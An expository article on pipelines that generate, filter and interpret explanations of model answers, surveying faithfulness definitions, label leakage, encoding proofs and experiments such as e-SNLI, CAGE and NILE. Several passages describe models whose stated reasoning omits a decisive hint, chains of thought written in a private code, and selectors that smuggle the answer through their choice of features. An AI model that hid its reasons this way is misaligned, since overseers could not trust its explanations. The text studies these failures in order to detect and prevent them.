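# Pipelines that generate, filter and interpret explanations of a model's answer, and what makes them faithful

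## The three stages of a pipeline

Some AI systems return an answer together with a written explanation of it. For example, a bank's software may flag an account and give the analyst a paragraph of reasons, or a language model may work through a problem in sentences before it replies. Such systems are often built as pipelines, in which components run in a fixed order. These pipelines have up to three stages. The *generator* writes one or more candidate explanations. An optional *filter* discards, ranks or corrects candidates. The *interpreter* reads the remaining candidates and produces the answer and explanation that the user sees.

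People cannot read the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network, so they usually have only the written explanation to go on. It helps them only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. An explanation that people find convincing is *plausible*, but it may not be faithful.

### The task and a worked example

Much of the research on these pipelines uses a task called natural language inference, in which a system labels the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* if the premise does neither. Researchers began using the task to test explanations after *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human explanations to an existing collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Paid workers saw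 each pair with its correct label, highlighted the words they thought essential, and wrote a sentence using those words to explain the label. In one pair, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The worker explained the *contradiction* label by noting that anyone holding a stick is using their hands.

*DINEX* (Zhou, Su and Gu, 2024) gives a simpler pair. The premise is "Children smiling and waving at camera" and the hypothesis is "The kids are frowning". The explanation is "One cannot be smiling and frowning at the same time", and the answer is "contradiction".

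To get several candidates for such a pair, a developer can build one generator per label. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, took the language model GPT-2 and trained three separate versions of it, each on human explanations for a single label. Every version then writes an explanation in support of its own label, whether or not that label is right. For the smiling children, suppose that the contradiction generator writes the sentence above, the entailment generator writes "Smiling is a kind of frowning", and the neutral generator writes "Children who wave may or may not be frowning". (The last two are inventions, to give the filter something to do.)

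The filter compares the three explanations. In LIREx, a system described by Zhou and colleagues, it passes on only the one with the highest confidence. If it worked well, such a filter would keep "One cannot be smiling and frowning at the same time" and drop the other two. The interpreter then reads that sentence and outputs "contradiction", and the user sees the label and the sentence together.

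In this layout each candidate explanation supports one label, so a filter that keeps a single candidate has more or less picked the answer. The interpreter may then need to do little more than recognise which label the explanation was written for. It may be able to do so from the explanation's wording or form alone, a weakness known as label leakage.

NILE has no separate filter. All three explanations reach its interpreter, which uses them to score each label and outputs the label with the highest score. In the simplest version, each explanation determines only the score for its own label. Another version extracts two numbers from each explanation, the evidence for its claim and the evidence against it. It counts evidence against entailment towards contradiction, and evidence against contradiction towards entailment. An entailment explanation as clearly false as "Smiling is a kind of frowning"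 therefore raises the score for contradiction. Evidence against the neutral explanation counts towards neither of the other labels, because a pair that is not neutral could be either.

### Three orders of work

Below, *x* is the question (here the premise and hypothesis together), *e* is the explanation and *y* is the answer. A system that outputs both an explanation and an answer needs, in effect, the probability of each pair given the question, p(y, e | x). Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) set out the ways to get this probability in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*

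Joint generation: one model learns p(y, e | x) directly.

Explain-then-predict: p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

Predict-then-explain: p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

In joint generation, a single model writes the label and the sentence about the children as one piece of text. In explain-then-predict, the sentence comes first, and a predictor then reads it and chooses the label. In predict-then-explain, a classifier first outputs the label "contradiction", and a second component then writes a sentence to explain it, given the premise, the hypothesis and the label.

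The two products are equal by the multiplication rule of probability. Two ideal systems, one of each kind, would produce the same answers with the same explanations equally often, so nobody could tell them apart from their output. The systems differ in the information each component had when it ran. In predict-then-explain, the explanation cannot have influenced the answer, because the answer already existed. The explanation can have influenced the answer in explain-then-predict, though the formula does not guarantee that it did.

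Developers also have reasons largely unrelated to faithfulness for choosing one order over the other. Human explanations cost far more to collect than labels do. Jang and Lukasiewicz point out that the predictor in predict-then-explain, p(y | x), can learn from examples that have only a label, whereas both components of explain-then-predict need explanations. Explain-then-predict is also at a disadvantage if its predictor is trained on human explanations, because in use it receives machine-written ones, which are often worse.

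*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) uses a notation that shows whether the interpreter receives the input as well as the explanation, which the name "explain-then-predict" doesn't specify. I is the input, R is the rationale (the paper's word for the explanation) and O is the output. Joint generation is I→OR. A pipeline whose interpreter receives only the explanation is I→R;R→O, and an interpreter that also receives the input is IR→O. Camburu and colleagues built their explain-then-predict model with an R→O interpreter. DINEX uses an IR→O interpreter, which receives the premise and hypothesis along with the sentence about smiling and frowning.

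*Chain of thought*, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer, is explain-then-predict inside a single model. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) formalizes the explanation as a series of steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The model samples each step from a distribution that depends on the question x and all earlier steps, then samples the answer y from p(y | x, s₁, …, sₙ). Summing over all possible chains gives the overall probability of the answer. The generator and interpreter are the same network, separated only by the point in the text where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. A developer can still add a filter by having the model write several chains and selecting one by some criterion.

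### The bypass

The question can influence the answer through the explanation. If the interpreter also sees the question, the question can influence the answer directly, which is called a *bypass*.

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a chain of thought as faithful if the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. This is one of several competing definitions. In ordinary explain-then-predict, p(e | x) · p(y | x, e), the answer y depends on both the question x and the explanation e. In the faithful process, p(e | x) · p(y | e), knowing the question should make no further difference to the answer once the explanation is given.

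In the example of the smiling children, an interpreter that sees both sentences could bypass the explanation and return "contradiction" directly from the words "smiling" and "frowning", whatever explanation the filter passed on. The user would still read that one cannot smile and frown at the same time, which is true and relevant but would have played no part in the answer.

The interpreter often needs to see the question, because many good explanations are incomplete without it. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person". If the premise puts a woman in the park, that sentence correctly explains both why "A person is in the park" is entailment and why "There is no person in the park" is contradiction. An interpreter that saw only the explanation would have to guess the label. Wang and colleagues also warn that a system trained from the start to get the answer from the explanation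 alone may learn to write explanations that just state the answer. In practice, language models therefore usually see the question while they answer, so they can still answer without relying on the explanation.

A finished answer does not show which path produced it, so researchers change one input and check whether the answer changes. One such change is a *counterfactual*, a slightly changed version of the question. For example, changing the premise to "Children frowning and waving at camera" turns the correct label from contradiction into entailment. If the answer changes when a researcher uses this premise but keeps the old explanation, the new premise must have affected the answer through the bypass. The researcher can also keep the question and substitute an explanation that supports a different label. If the answer stays the same, it probably depended little on the explanation.

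### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) introduces the problem with an example of an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Someone adds a misleading hint to a language model's prompt. The model switches its answer to match the hint, but its chain of thought hardly changes and never mentions the hint. The reasoning looks sensible to a reader but leaves out the decisive influence on the answer.

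Camburu and colleagues illustrate a faithful but implausible explanation with a classifier from earlier work that sorted documents into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It relied on words in the documents' headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". The explanation "the header contains the word 'Posting'" would describe the classifier's behaviour well, but hardly anyone would accept it as a reason for calling a text Christian or atheist. It would still be useful because it would show that the classifier is broken.

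An explanation can be correct without being faithful. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, quotes a definition by Camburu according to which faithfulness concerns the model's decision process, and a sound argument for the right answer may have nothing to do with that process. This is a problem for generators that learn by imitating human explanations, since imitation rewards text that resembles a good human reason. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation carefully, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They illustrate the danger with a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

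### Explaining an answer that already exists

The same stages can also explain a decision that another model has already made. Lenders, for instance, score applicants with statistical models that work on tables of figures and produce no text. The pipeline then builds its explanation from *attribution scores*, each of which estimates how much one input feature contributed to the model's output. For a model that reads text, the features can be individual words or word fragments, as Sun (2026) describes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

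SHAP values are the most widely used scores for tabular data. A feature's SHAP value is the change it makes to the prediction, averaged over the possible combinations of the other features. For example, a hypothetical lender's model might use two features, loan length and account balance, to predict the risk of default. It predicts 0.30 with neither feature, 0.50 with only loan length, 0.40 with only account balance, and 0.70 with both. Loan length adds 0.20 if it is included first and 0.30 if it is included second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. Account balance adds 0.10 or 0.20, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.40, which is the difference between 0.30 and 0.70.

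*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to have a language model, GPT-4, turn such values into a narrative. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) use a method that has since become common. A model predicts whether an applicant is a bad credit risk. Software computes a SHAP value for every feature and keeps the three features with the largest absolute values. A language model then writes the explanation, using those features and their SHAP values, a note on what SHAP values mean, the applicant's details, and averages or distributions for accepted applicants. One rejected applicant learns that the requested term of 48 months is far longer than the average of about 18 among approved applicants, that the checking account balance also counted against the application, and that the credit history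 counted in its favour.

Here the generator computes the scores, so it produces numbers rather than the sentences that earlier generators wrote. The filter keeps the largest few, and the language model interprets them. Banks already run such systems. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at OCBC in Singapore that scores customers for signs that they are laundering the proceeds of fraud. Its classifier uses 280 features. The ten with the largest SHAP values go to a language model, which is instructed to cite only those ten, and an analyst reads the result. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) sorts explanation methods by the roles of their components, but cautions that such a mapping does not establish that an explanation is faithful.

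The model now answers the question first, then scores for that answer are computed from the model, and the interpreter turns the scores into prose. This is predict-then-explain with a measurement in the middle. The interpreter has no influence on the decision, so the bypass is no longer a concern. Unlike a generator that only imitates human explanations, the interpreter also has scores from the model to be faithful to.

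Each stage can still make the explanation less faithful. The scores are estimates, and *How good is my story?* (2024) states that checking a narrative against its table of scores tests faithfulness to the model only if the table is faithful. The filter at OCBC drops 270 features that each contributed less to the prediction but may together have contributed a good deal. The language model tends to add reasons, such as why a longer loan should be riskier. SHAP values contain no such reasons, so comparing the prose with the scores cannot confirm or refute them.

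## What theory says a pipeline can guarantee

Whether a narrative written from SHAP values can be faithful depends on the definition, and researchers use several.

### Definitions of faithfulness

The definition by Jacovi and Goldberg refers to a model's true reasoning process, but they point out that nobody has settled what such a process is or how to compare two of them. Researchers have relied on tests instead, which rest on three assumptions:

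- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always agree.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is therefore unfaithful if its explanation changes a lot while the input and the answer hardly change.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Researchers can therefore delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and expect the answer to change.

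These assumptions are shaky. One model may have memorised every sum up to 100 while another calculates them, yet both will give the same answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also think yes-or-no verdicts on faithfulness are unproductive, because an explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and so will always diverge from it on some input. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs.

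*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) separates two properties that other papers had treated as one. An explanation has *explanatory* faithfulness if it reflects how the model reached its decision. *Causal* faithfulness also requires that the decision depended on the explanation. The lender's narrative could have explanatory faithfulness but not causal faithfulness, because the lender's model had already made the decision.

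Causal dependence is not enough to make an explanation faithful, according to Siegel and colleagues, because a model might use words differently from people. The words' meanings could drift during training, or the model could learn to hide a code in ordinary sentences. An explanation also needs to leave out factors that didn't affect the answer. One that copies the whole question mentions every factor that did, but doesn't show the reader which ones they are.

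Researchers also disagree about what the tests measure. Parcalabescu and Frank argued in 2023 that many of them detect only self-consistency, because they ignore the model's inner workings. Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing an input shifts the model's output, the model's reasoning depends on that input, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects this. The reply seems right, but it covers only the inputs that someone thought to change.

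Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set a higher standard for chains of thought. For them, a faithful explanation is a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, meaning a simplified account that gets the important causes and their relations right. They list four requirements. In their example, a model must find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. Its chain of thought calculates a hypotenuse of 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

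- *Causal relevance*: each step matters to the answer. If a researcher replaces a step with its negation and the model still answers 30, that step was irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer depends on the reasoning. Suppose someone adds a false hint that the three sides sum to 32 cm, and the model changes its last step and its answer to 32 without mentioning the hint. The written steps are then not the real reason for the answer.
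- *Completeness*: the explanation includes every critical cause. The chain that omits the hint fails here as well.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning meets the appropriate standards, such as logical correctness.

A chain can fail some of these conditions and meet others. If it gives the hypotenuse as 16 cm and later adds 13 cm instead without comment, it violates relevance, completeness and soundness, but the answer may still depend on it. A chain that leaves out a memorised shortcut the model also used may violate only completeness.

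It is probably better to treat soundness as separate from faithfulness. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly, yet they also call their four requirements, including soundness, jointly necessary. Suppose the model actually miscalculates the hypotenuse as 16 cm and answers 33 cm, and the chain records exactly that. This chain is faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. They also warn against judging faithfulness by whether answers are correct, because people need explanations of a model's mistakes too.

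### What the structure guarantees

A developer can secure part of this by design, before running any test. If the interpreter receives the explanation *e* and nothing else, there is no bypass. For every question *x* and answer *y*,

p(y | x, e) = p(y | e)

If two questions lead to the same explanation, the interpreter must give each answer with the same probability for both. The answer therefore cannot contain more information about the question than the explanation does. In symbols, I(x; y) ≤ I(x; e), where x is the question, y the answer, e the explanation, and I the mutual information between two variables. An interpreter that ignored the explanations would do no better than guessing, so if the system does better, its answers must depend on them.

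The guarantee holds only if the interpreter has no other source of information about the question, such as internal values it shares with the generator. Even then, it does not ensure that the interpreter uses the reasons in the explanation, because an explanation that quotes the whole question satisfies the equation and lets the interpreter answer from the quotation alone.

Researchers have used this design mainly with highlights, which are explanations made of words from the input. A *selector* (the generator) picks the words, and a *predictor* (the interpreter) receives only those words and gives the answer. By the usual standard, a highlight is faithful if it was provably the predictor's only input. A second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), argues that highlights can meet this standard and still mislead people.

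The guarantee does not cover why the selector chose those words. In an invented example, a reviewer enjoys a film about the history of Iran but is disappointed that it is so short. "Iran" happens to be correlated with negative reviews in the training data, so the selector classifies the review as negative. But it has learned to imitate human highlights, and people would avoid citing "Iran" as a reason, so it passes on only the word "disappointed", from which the predictor also predicts "negative". The structural guarantee holds because the predictor received only that word, but the system would have classified the review as positive if the film had been about Hawaii.

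"Disappointed" is a fairly weak clue on its own, since people also write "not disappointed". It becomes a strong clue because the selector passes it on only after classifying the review as negative. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a hidden predict-select-predict chain. The same could happen with written explanations. A generator might predict "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "not", then write a sensible sentence about smiling and frowning.

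Hiding the question can also reduce accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg collected results for three selector-predictor systems, whose error rates ranged from no higher than those of models that read the full text to 199 per cent higher. The models compared were not always closely matched.

Their remedy, *predict-select-verify*, reverses the order. The predictor first answers from the full text, then the selector picks some words, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. This removes the accuracy loss, and the user knows that the highlighted words are enough to produce the answer, though the predictor may have relied on other words when it read the full text. Suppose it labelled the film review negative because of "Iran". If the selector picks "disappointed", and that word alone also yields "negative", the check succeeds and the user never learns about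 "Iran".

### How an explanation can leak the answer

Label leakage is a different weakness, because here the interpreter never uses the explanation's reasons. Suppose that a generator settles on a label and then picks one of three templates:

- "One cannot be … and … at the same time" for contradiction
- "… is a kind of …" for entailment
- "… may or may not be …" for neutral

A label with three possible values contains at most log₂(3) bits of information, or about 1.58. A choice among three equally likely templates carries that much, so the template alone can convey the label. The interpreter can therefore work without using the words that fill the gaps. It could answer "contradiction" even to a nonsensical explanation such as "One cannot be purple and Tuesday at the same time". The answer would still depend on the question only through the explanation, as the structural guarantee requires.

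The code need not be perfect. If the generator uses the matching template 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent, the template still carries about 1.02 bits, and an interpreter that reads only the template will recover the generator's label 90 per cent of the time. Shortening the explanations would hardly help, because even twelve words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry up to about 159 bits, a hundred times what is needed to encode the label.

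Some connection between form and label is harmless, because "cannot be both" is a natural way to explain a contradiction. Guessing the label from the template therefore does not prove leakage. Showing leakage requires checking whether the interpreter's answer would change if the content changed but the form stayed the same, which is why Kumar and Talukdar tested NILE for leakage.

Jacovi and Goldberg call such cases *Trojan explanations* and looked for them in three highlighting systems. They trained a separate classifier to guess each system's answer from only the positions of the highlighted words. On news articles in four categories, the first classifier was right 35 to 42 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. A second classifier used only the length of the highlighted text and its counts of capitals and certain punctuation marks. It was right 43 to 48 per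 cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent when it used the same counts from the full articles. They acknowledge that these results show only that the signals were available, not that the predictors used them.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a more general definition. An explanation *encodes* the answer if it predicts the answer better than the values it displays should allow. They formalize this as conditional dependence, meaning that the generator's choice of inputs provides information about the answer beyond what the inputs themselves provide. They also found encoding in explanations written by a large language model, so the problem extends beyond networks that pick out words or pixels.

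### Proofs for jointly trained networks

For some systems leakage is the best solution to the problem that their developers set. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied selectors and predictors that learn together. The selector chooses a set *s* of input features, and the predictor *q* sees those features, with a blank in place of each of the others. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average value of

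log q(y | x with only s visible) − λ · R(s)

The first term rewards correct predictions. The penalty R(s) grows with the number of selected features, and λ sets its weight.

Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution selects at most one feature. The selector works out the label itself and signals it through its choice of feature. For example, it could show only feature 1 for the first label and only feature 2 for the second. The predictor learns which feature stands for which label and doesn't need the feature's value.

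A system called L2X came close to this in practice. It selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor named the digit correctly 96 per cent of the time. The pixel's position can convey the digit, even though its value alone reveals too little to identify the digit that accurately. Choosing one of 784 pixels can carry about 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3.

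A second proof concerns features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death among patients with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, might determine whether heart imaging or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector can pass the predictor the imaging for one group of patients and the X-ray for the other. This choice already encodes the patient's group, so the best solution leaves troponin out of every explanation even though it mattered for every patient.

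Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, extended these results to what they call *switch features*. The answer depends on which of several ranges such a feature falls into, and its exact value within the range does not matter. In their example, a café's profit depends on one set of drinks below 20°C and another set above it. The proof constructs a cheat:

1. Start with an honest selector, which always includes the temperature.
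2. Change it to leave out the temperature on every warm day.
3. Change the predictor to treat a missing temperature as "warm".

The predictions stay just as good, and the warm-day explanations use one feature fewer, so the pair scores better than the one without leakage. If 60 per cent of days are warm, leakage hides the temperature on those days, although it mattered on every day. More generally, leakage can hide a switch feature at least as often as the feature falls into its most common range. Unlike the earlier proofs, this one also covers numerical answers and any number of labels.

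Ellinson and colleagues stress that this result shows only that the cheat exists. Training may never find it, though in their experiments it often seems to have come close. They used artificial data whose switch feature fell on each side of the threshold half the time. In one set of runs with uncorrelated features, L2X identified the switch feature in only 58 per cent of cases, and a similar system, INVASE, in only 55 per cent. Two systems designed to prevent leakage identified it in more than 99 per cent.

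One of these, by Jethani and colleagues, first trains the predictor on randomly chosen features. A random choice reveals nothing about the label, so the predictor has no code to learn. The selector must then work with that fixed predictor. This is stricter than training the two networks separately, because a predictor that learns from the selector's choices can still pick up a code. FRESH, which trains its selector first and then its predictor, was among the systems in which Jacovi and Goldberg found telltale patterns.

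The other, Hide&Seek, replaces hidden features with random values instead of blanks. Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage becomes impossible if these values come from the correct distribution given the visible features, because the predictor cannot distinguish real values from replacements. But their derivation treats the choice of hidden features as fixed. Suppose that half of all days are warm and a selector hides the temperature only on those days, substituting the temperature of a random day. The predictor then receives a warm reading only on warm days, so the reading still leaks information. This method of cheating is less effective than using blanks because half the warm days now look cold, which may be why the system did so well in the experiments.

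These proofs apply to networks that select parts of an input, and do not directly cover a language model that writes sentences. But the incentive is the same whenever a developer trains a generator and an interpreter together and rewards only correct answers, and sentences give the generator far more ways to encode the answer.

### Tasks that need the chain of thought

The structural guarantee requires hiding the question from the interpreter, which is rarely done with language models. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that holds even when the interpreter sees the question, but only for some tasks.

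A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers. Information passes through those layers once for each token (a word or part of a word) the model produces, so one pass can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. A longer question gives the model more to process in parallel but doesn't raise that limit. To perform more steps in sequence, the model must write a token and read it back in the next pass, as it does in a chain of thought.

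The proof treats one pass as a *shallow circuit*, a network of simple logic and counting gates whose depth does not grow with the input. A constant number of passes is still a shallow circuit. He and colleagues define a task's *ceiling* as the highest accuracy that any shallow circuit of a given depth and size can reach. A task is *maximally serial* if, for long enough inputs, its ceiling exceeds guessing by at most a negligible margin.

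Now let the model write its chain of thought, and replace the chain with something that does not depend on what it contained, such as a row of dots or a copy of the question. A shallow circuit can produce the replacement, and the model then needs one more pass to answer. The whole procedure is shallow, so

accuracy without the chain ≤ ceiling of the task

On a maximally serial task, any accuracy above chance must come from the content of the chain of thought. Training cannot change this, because the limit applies to every transformer of this kind.

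The main example from He and colleagues uses an object with 60 possible orientations. The question lists *n* rotations, and the model must name the final orientation. The order of the rotations matters, so counting how often each occurs is not enough. A model can solve the task by writing out a chain of the orientations after each rotation, and small transformers trained to do this were always right on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the chain, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about what guessing gives (1.7 per cent). Qwen3-32B, a much larger open model, scored 62 per cent on lists of four rotations with its chain, but no Qwen3 model tested scored above 3 per cent without one.

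The theorem's limit may not be the only reason accuracy fell in this experiment, since accuracy also fell to the level of guessing on similar tasks where the theorem allows 100 per cent without a chain. A model that has learned to rely on a chain may fail without one even if another model could succeed. Experiments that remove the chain therefore reflect a particular model's habits as well as the limit on what any model can do. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, replacing the chain lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points. The highest accuracy possible there without a chain is unknown, so it is unclear how much of the drop was unavoidable.

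The proof assumes that the number of layers and the length of the final answer are fixed, and that the number of bits the model uses to store each value grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The result for rotations also rests on a standard but unproved conjecture that shallow circuits cannot do everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can (NC¹ ⊄ TC⁰). For models that store every value with a constant number of bits, He and colleagues have a version that does not need this conjecture. Their example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, for which the ceiling is provably close to 50 per cent. Both results apply only to inputs above a certain length, which depends on the model, so they imply little about short questions.

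The theorem doesn't cover many everyday tasks. A model can probably label the smiling and frowning children in one pass, so its chain of thought might play no part in producing the answer. A task the theorem normally covers also loses the guarantee if the prompt includes the answer as a hint, because the model can copy it in one pass.

Even on a maximally serial task, the theorem guarantees only that the answer depends causally on the chain. The chain may still include irrelevant steps and omit some causes of the answer, and He and colleagues note that it need not be faithful or readable. It could consist of correct intermediate results written in a private code. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain can be a necessary part of the computation on hard problems, and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task.

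### Can a model explain its own answer?

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a language model cannot really explain an answer it has already given. When asked to, the model runs again and predicts more text. A real explanation would draw on the training data, parameters or internal activity that produced the answer, and the model's text cannot reflect these if the model has no access to them. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe, and thinks the same applies when the user requests the answer and the explanation together.

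The lawyers in a well-known New York case had a related problem. They filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and appeared in legal databases, but this reply had no more authority than the output they were checking.

Sarkar's conclusion requires that the model have no access to the process that produced its answer, which is too strong an assumption for a transformer. At each position in a text, a transformer uses internal values that it computed at earlier positions. When the explanation follows the answer in the same conversation, the model can therefore use many of the values that helped to produce the answer. This record is partial because each layer reads only the layer below it, so later positions never read the top layer's values. The model also may not be able to put the record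 into words.

A model may also have information about itself that outsiders lack, even without a record of a particular run. Suppose a user asks whether it would still have answered "contradiction" if the children had been frowning. The same model processes this new question, so it may be able to work out what it would have answered, whereas an outsider would have to guess or run the test. Experiments on self-knowledge can test whether models use this advantage well.

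Some pipelines do not require the model to have any information about itself. In explain-then-predict, the model writes the explanation before it makes the prediction, so the explanation does not have to describe a process that has already finished. In a pipeline based on SHAP values, the language model reports what other software has measured.

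## Experiments with models that answer from their own explanation

In an explain-then-predict pipeline, the explanation can influence the answer only if the interpreter uses it. In the systems below, the interpreter is a trained network, and which information it uses from the explanation depends largely on its training.

### Early systems

Camburu and colleagues trained two networks separately on e-SNLI. The generator read the premise and hypothesis and wrote an explanation, and the classifier read only the explanation and chose a label. Both were LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text word by word. The classifier was 96.83 per cent accurate with human explanations and 81.71 per cent accurate with generated ones. A predict-then-explain version, whose classifier read the premise and hypothesis directly, was slightly more accurate than the version using generated explanations,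 at 83.96 per cent.

The explain-then-predict system's explanations were more often correct. Camburu and colleagues checked the first 100 test pairs by hand and judged 64 per cent of its explanations correct, compared with 35 per cent of the predict-then-explain system's explanations for correct labels. They concluded that when the explain-then-predict system gets a label right, it is more likely to do so for the right reasons. The comparison was slightly uneven because they selected one system for its explanations and the other for its labels.

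Another of their experiments gives better support for using explanations. Some words in the hypothesis hint at the label. For example, "nobody" is common in contradictions. A network that saw only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right, but only about 7 of 100 explanations. The hints that helped it guess labels were therefore not enough for it to write correct explanations.

Kumar and Talukdar were not convinced that such a system's explanations are the reasons for its answers. To explain the correct label, the generator must first determine which label is correct. Human explanations also take different forms for different labels, which makes label leakage possible. A classifier could reach the 96.83 per cent accuracy on human explanations by using either the reasons they give or their form, so the accuracy does not show which it used.

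In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) built CAGE, a system whose interpreter receives the question as well as the explanation. They used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A paid worker explained the right answer, "have fun", by writing "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

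Rajani and colleagues collected such explanations for 7,610 training questions and trained GPT, an early language model, to write similar ones without access to the answer. BERT, a transformer suited to classification, then scored each answer choice using the question and the explanation. Accuracy on the development questions rose from 63.8 per cent without explanations to 72.6 per cent with them. On the test questions, CAGE scored 64.7 per cent, about ten percentage points above the best earlier model.

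The explanations did influence BERT's answers. When Rajani and colleagues rewrote the explanations for 50 random questions to be misleading, accuracy fell from 60 to 30 per cent, well below the 50 per cent of a model without explanations. The sample is small, but a difference of 15 questions is unlikely to be due to chance. BERT was not simply copying answers from the explanations, since only 43 per cent of them contained any of the answer choices, and only about a fifth of those contained the one BERT chose.

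The benefit disappeared on a harder version of the test with five choices per question, where CAGE scored 55.7 per cent and BERT alone scored 56.7. Some explanations contained the right answer to questions that CAGE got wrong. One explanation was that a "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens", but BERT still chose a different answer.

Rajani and colleagues also tried the reverse order, in which GPT wrote its explanation after seeing the answer. The two kinds of explanation were often identical or differed only in word order, so a user could hardly have told them apart. People who read only the explanation guessed the model's answer 42 per cent of the time with either kind.

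Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, found a likely reason why this design works unevenly. They used a newer collection of explanations for CommonsenseQA, in which people argue for the right choice and against the wrong ones. BERT, trained and tested on these, scored 94.5 per cent. When GPT-2 wrote the test explanations instead, the same BERT model scored 25.3 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The human explanations used in training almost always supported the right answer, so BERT learned to follow explanations but not to handle bad ones. An interpreter can therefore depend heavily on its explanations and still answer most questions wrongly.

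Further training on GPT-2's explanations raised the score to 46.0 per cent, compared with 33.8 per cent for BERT without explanations. But Rajani and colleagues got a far higher score from BERT on five-choice questions, so the gain may be due more to a weak baseline than to the explanations. On e-SNLI, the same extra training raised accuracy from 84.4 to 86.6 per cent, still below the 89.8 per cent that BERT reached without explanations.

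Kunz and colleagues also compared two versions of GPT-2 as generators, one trained only to explain and one trained to answer as well. Human raters found valid reasoning in 28.5 per cent of the first model's explanations but only 10.7 per cent of the second's. BERT scored about the same with explanations from either model (46.0 and 46.8 per cent). Human ratings of an explanation are evidently a poor guide to how useful it is to an interpreter.

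### How NILE scores its explanations

Kumar and Talukdar designed NILE to test whether the interpreter used the explanations' content. Each of its three generators produces an explanation supporting a different label, so the interpreter always receives explanations of all three forms.

In one pair, the premise is that a child reaches up to touch the propeller of a parked plane, and the hypothesis is that a child is playing with a ball. The entailment generator wrote "A propeller is a type of ball." The contradiction generator wrote that a child cannot touch a propeller while playing with a ball, and the neutral generator wrote that reaching for the propeller does not mean the child is playing with a ball. The entailment explanation is plainly false, but the other two are defensible, so the interpreter cannot reach the correct label, contradiction, just by ruling out a false explanation.

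The interpreter is RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. In the *Independent* version it reads the question *x* (the premise and hypothesis) with one explanation at a time. If *e*ₖ is the explanation written for label *k*, that label's score is

score(k) = w · F(x, eₖ)

Here F is the list of numbers that RoBERTa computes from the text, and w is a list of learned weights shared by all three labels. Softmax turns the three scores into probabilities, and the model predicts the label with the highest score.

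The *Aggregate* version, which weighs the evidence for and against each explanation's claim, computes its scores as follows:

score(entailment) = log(exp(for_E) + exp(against_C))

score(contradiction) = log(exp(for_C) + exp(against_E))

score(neutral) = for_N

E, C and N mark the entailment, contradiction and neutral explanations. The combination of logarithm and exponentials works like a soft maximum, so one strong piece of evidence is enough to give a label a high score.

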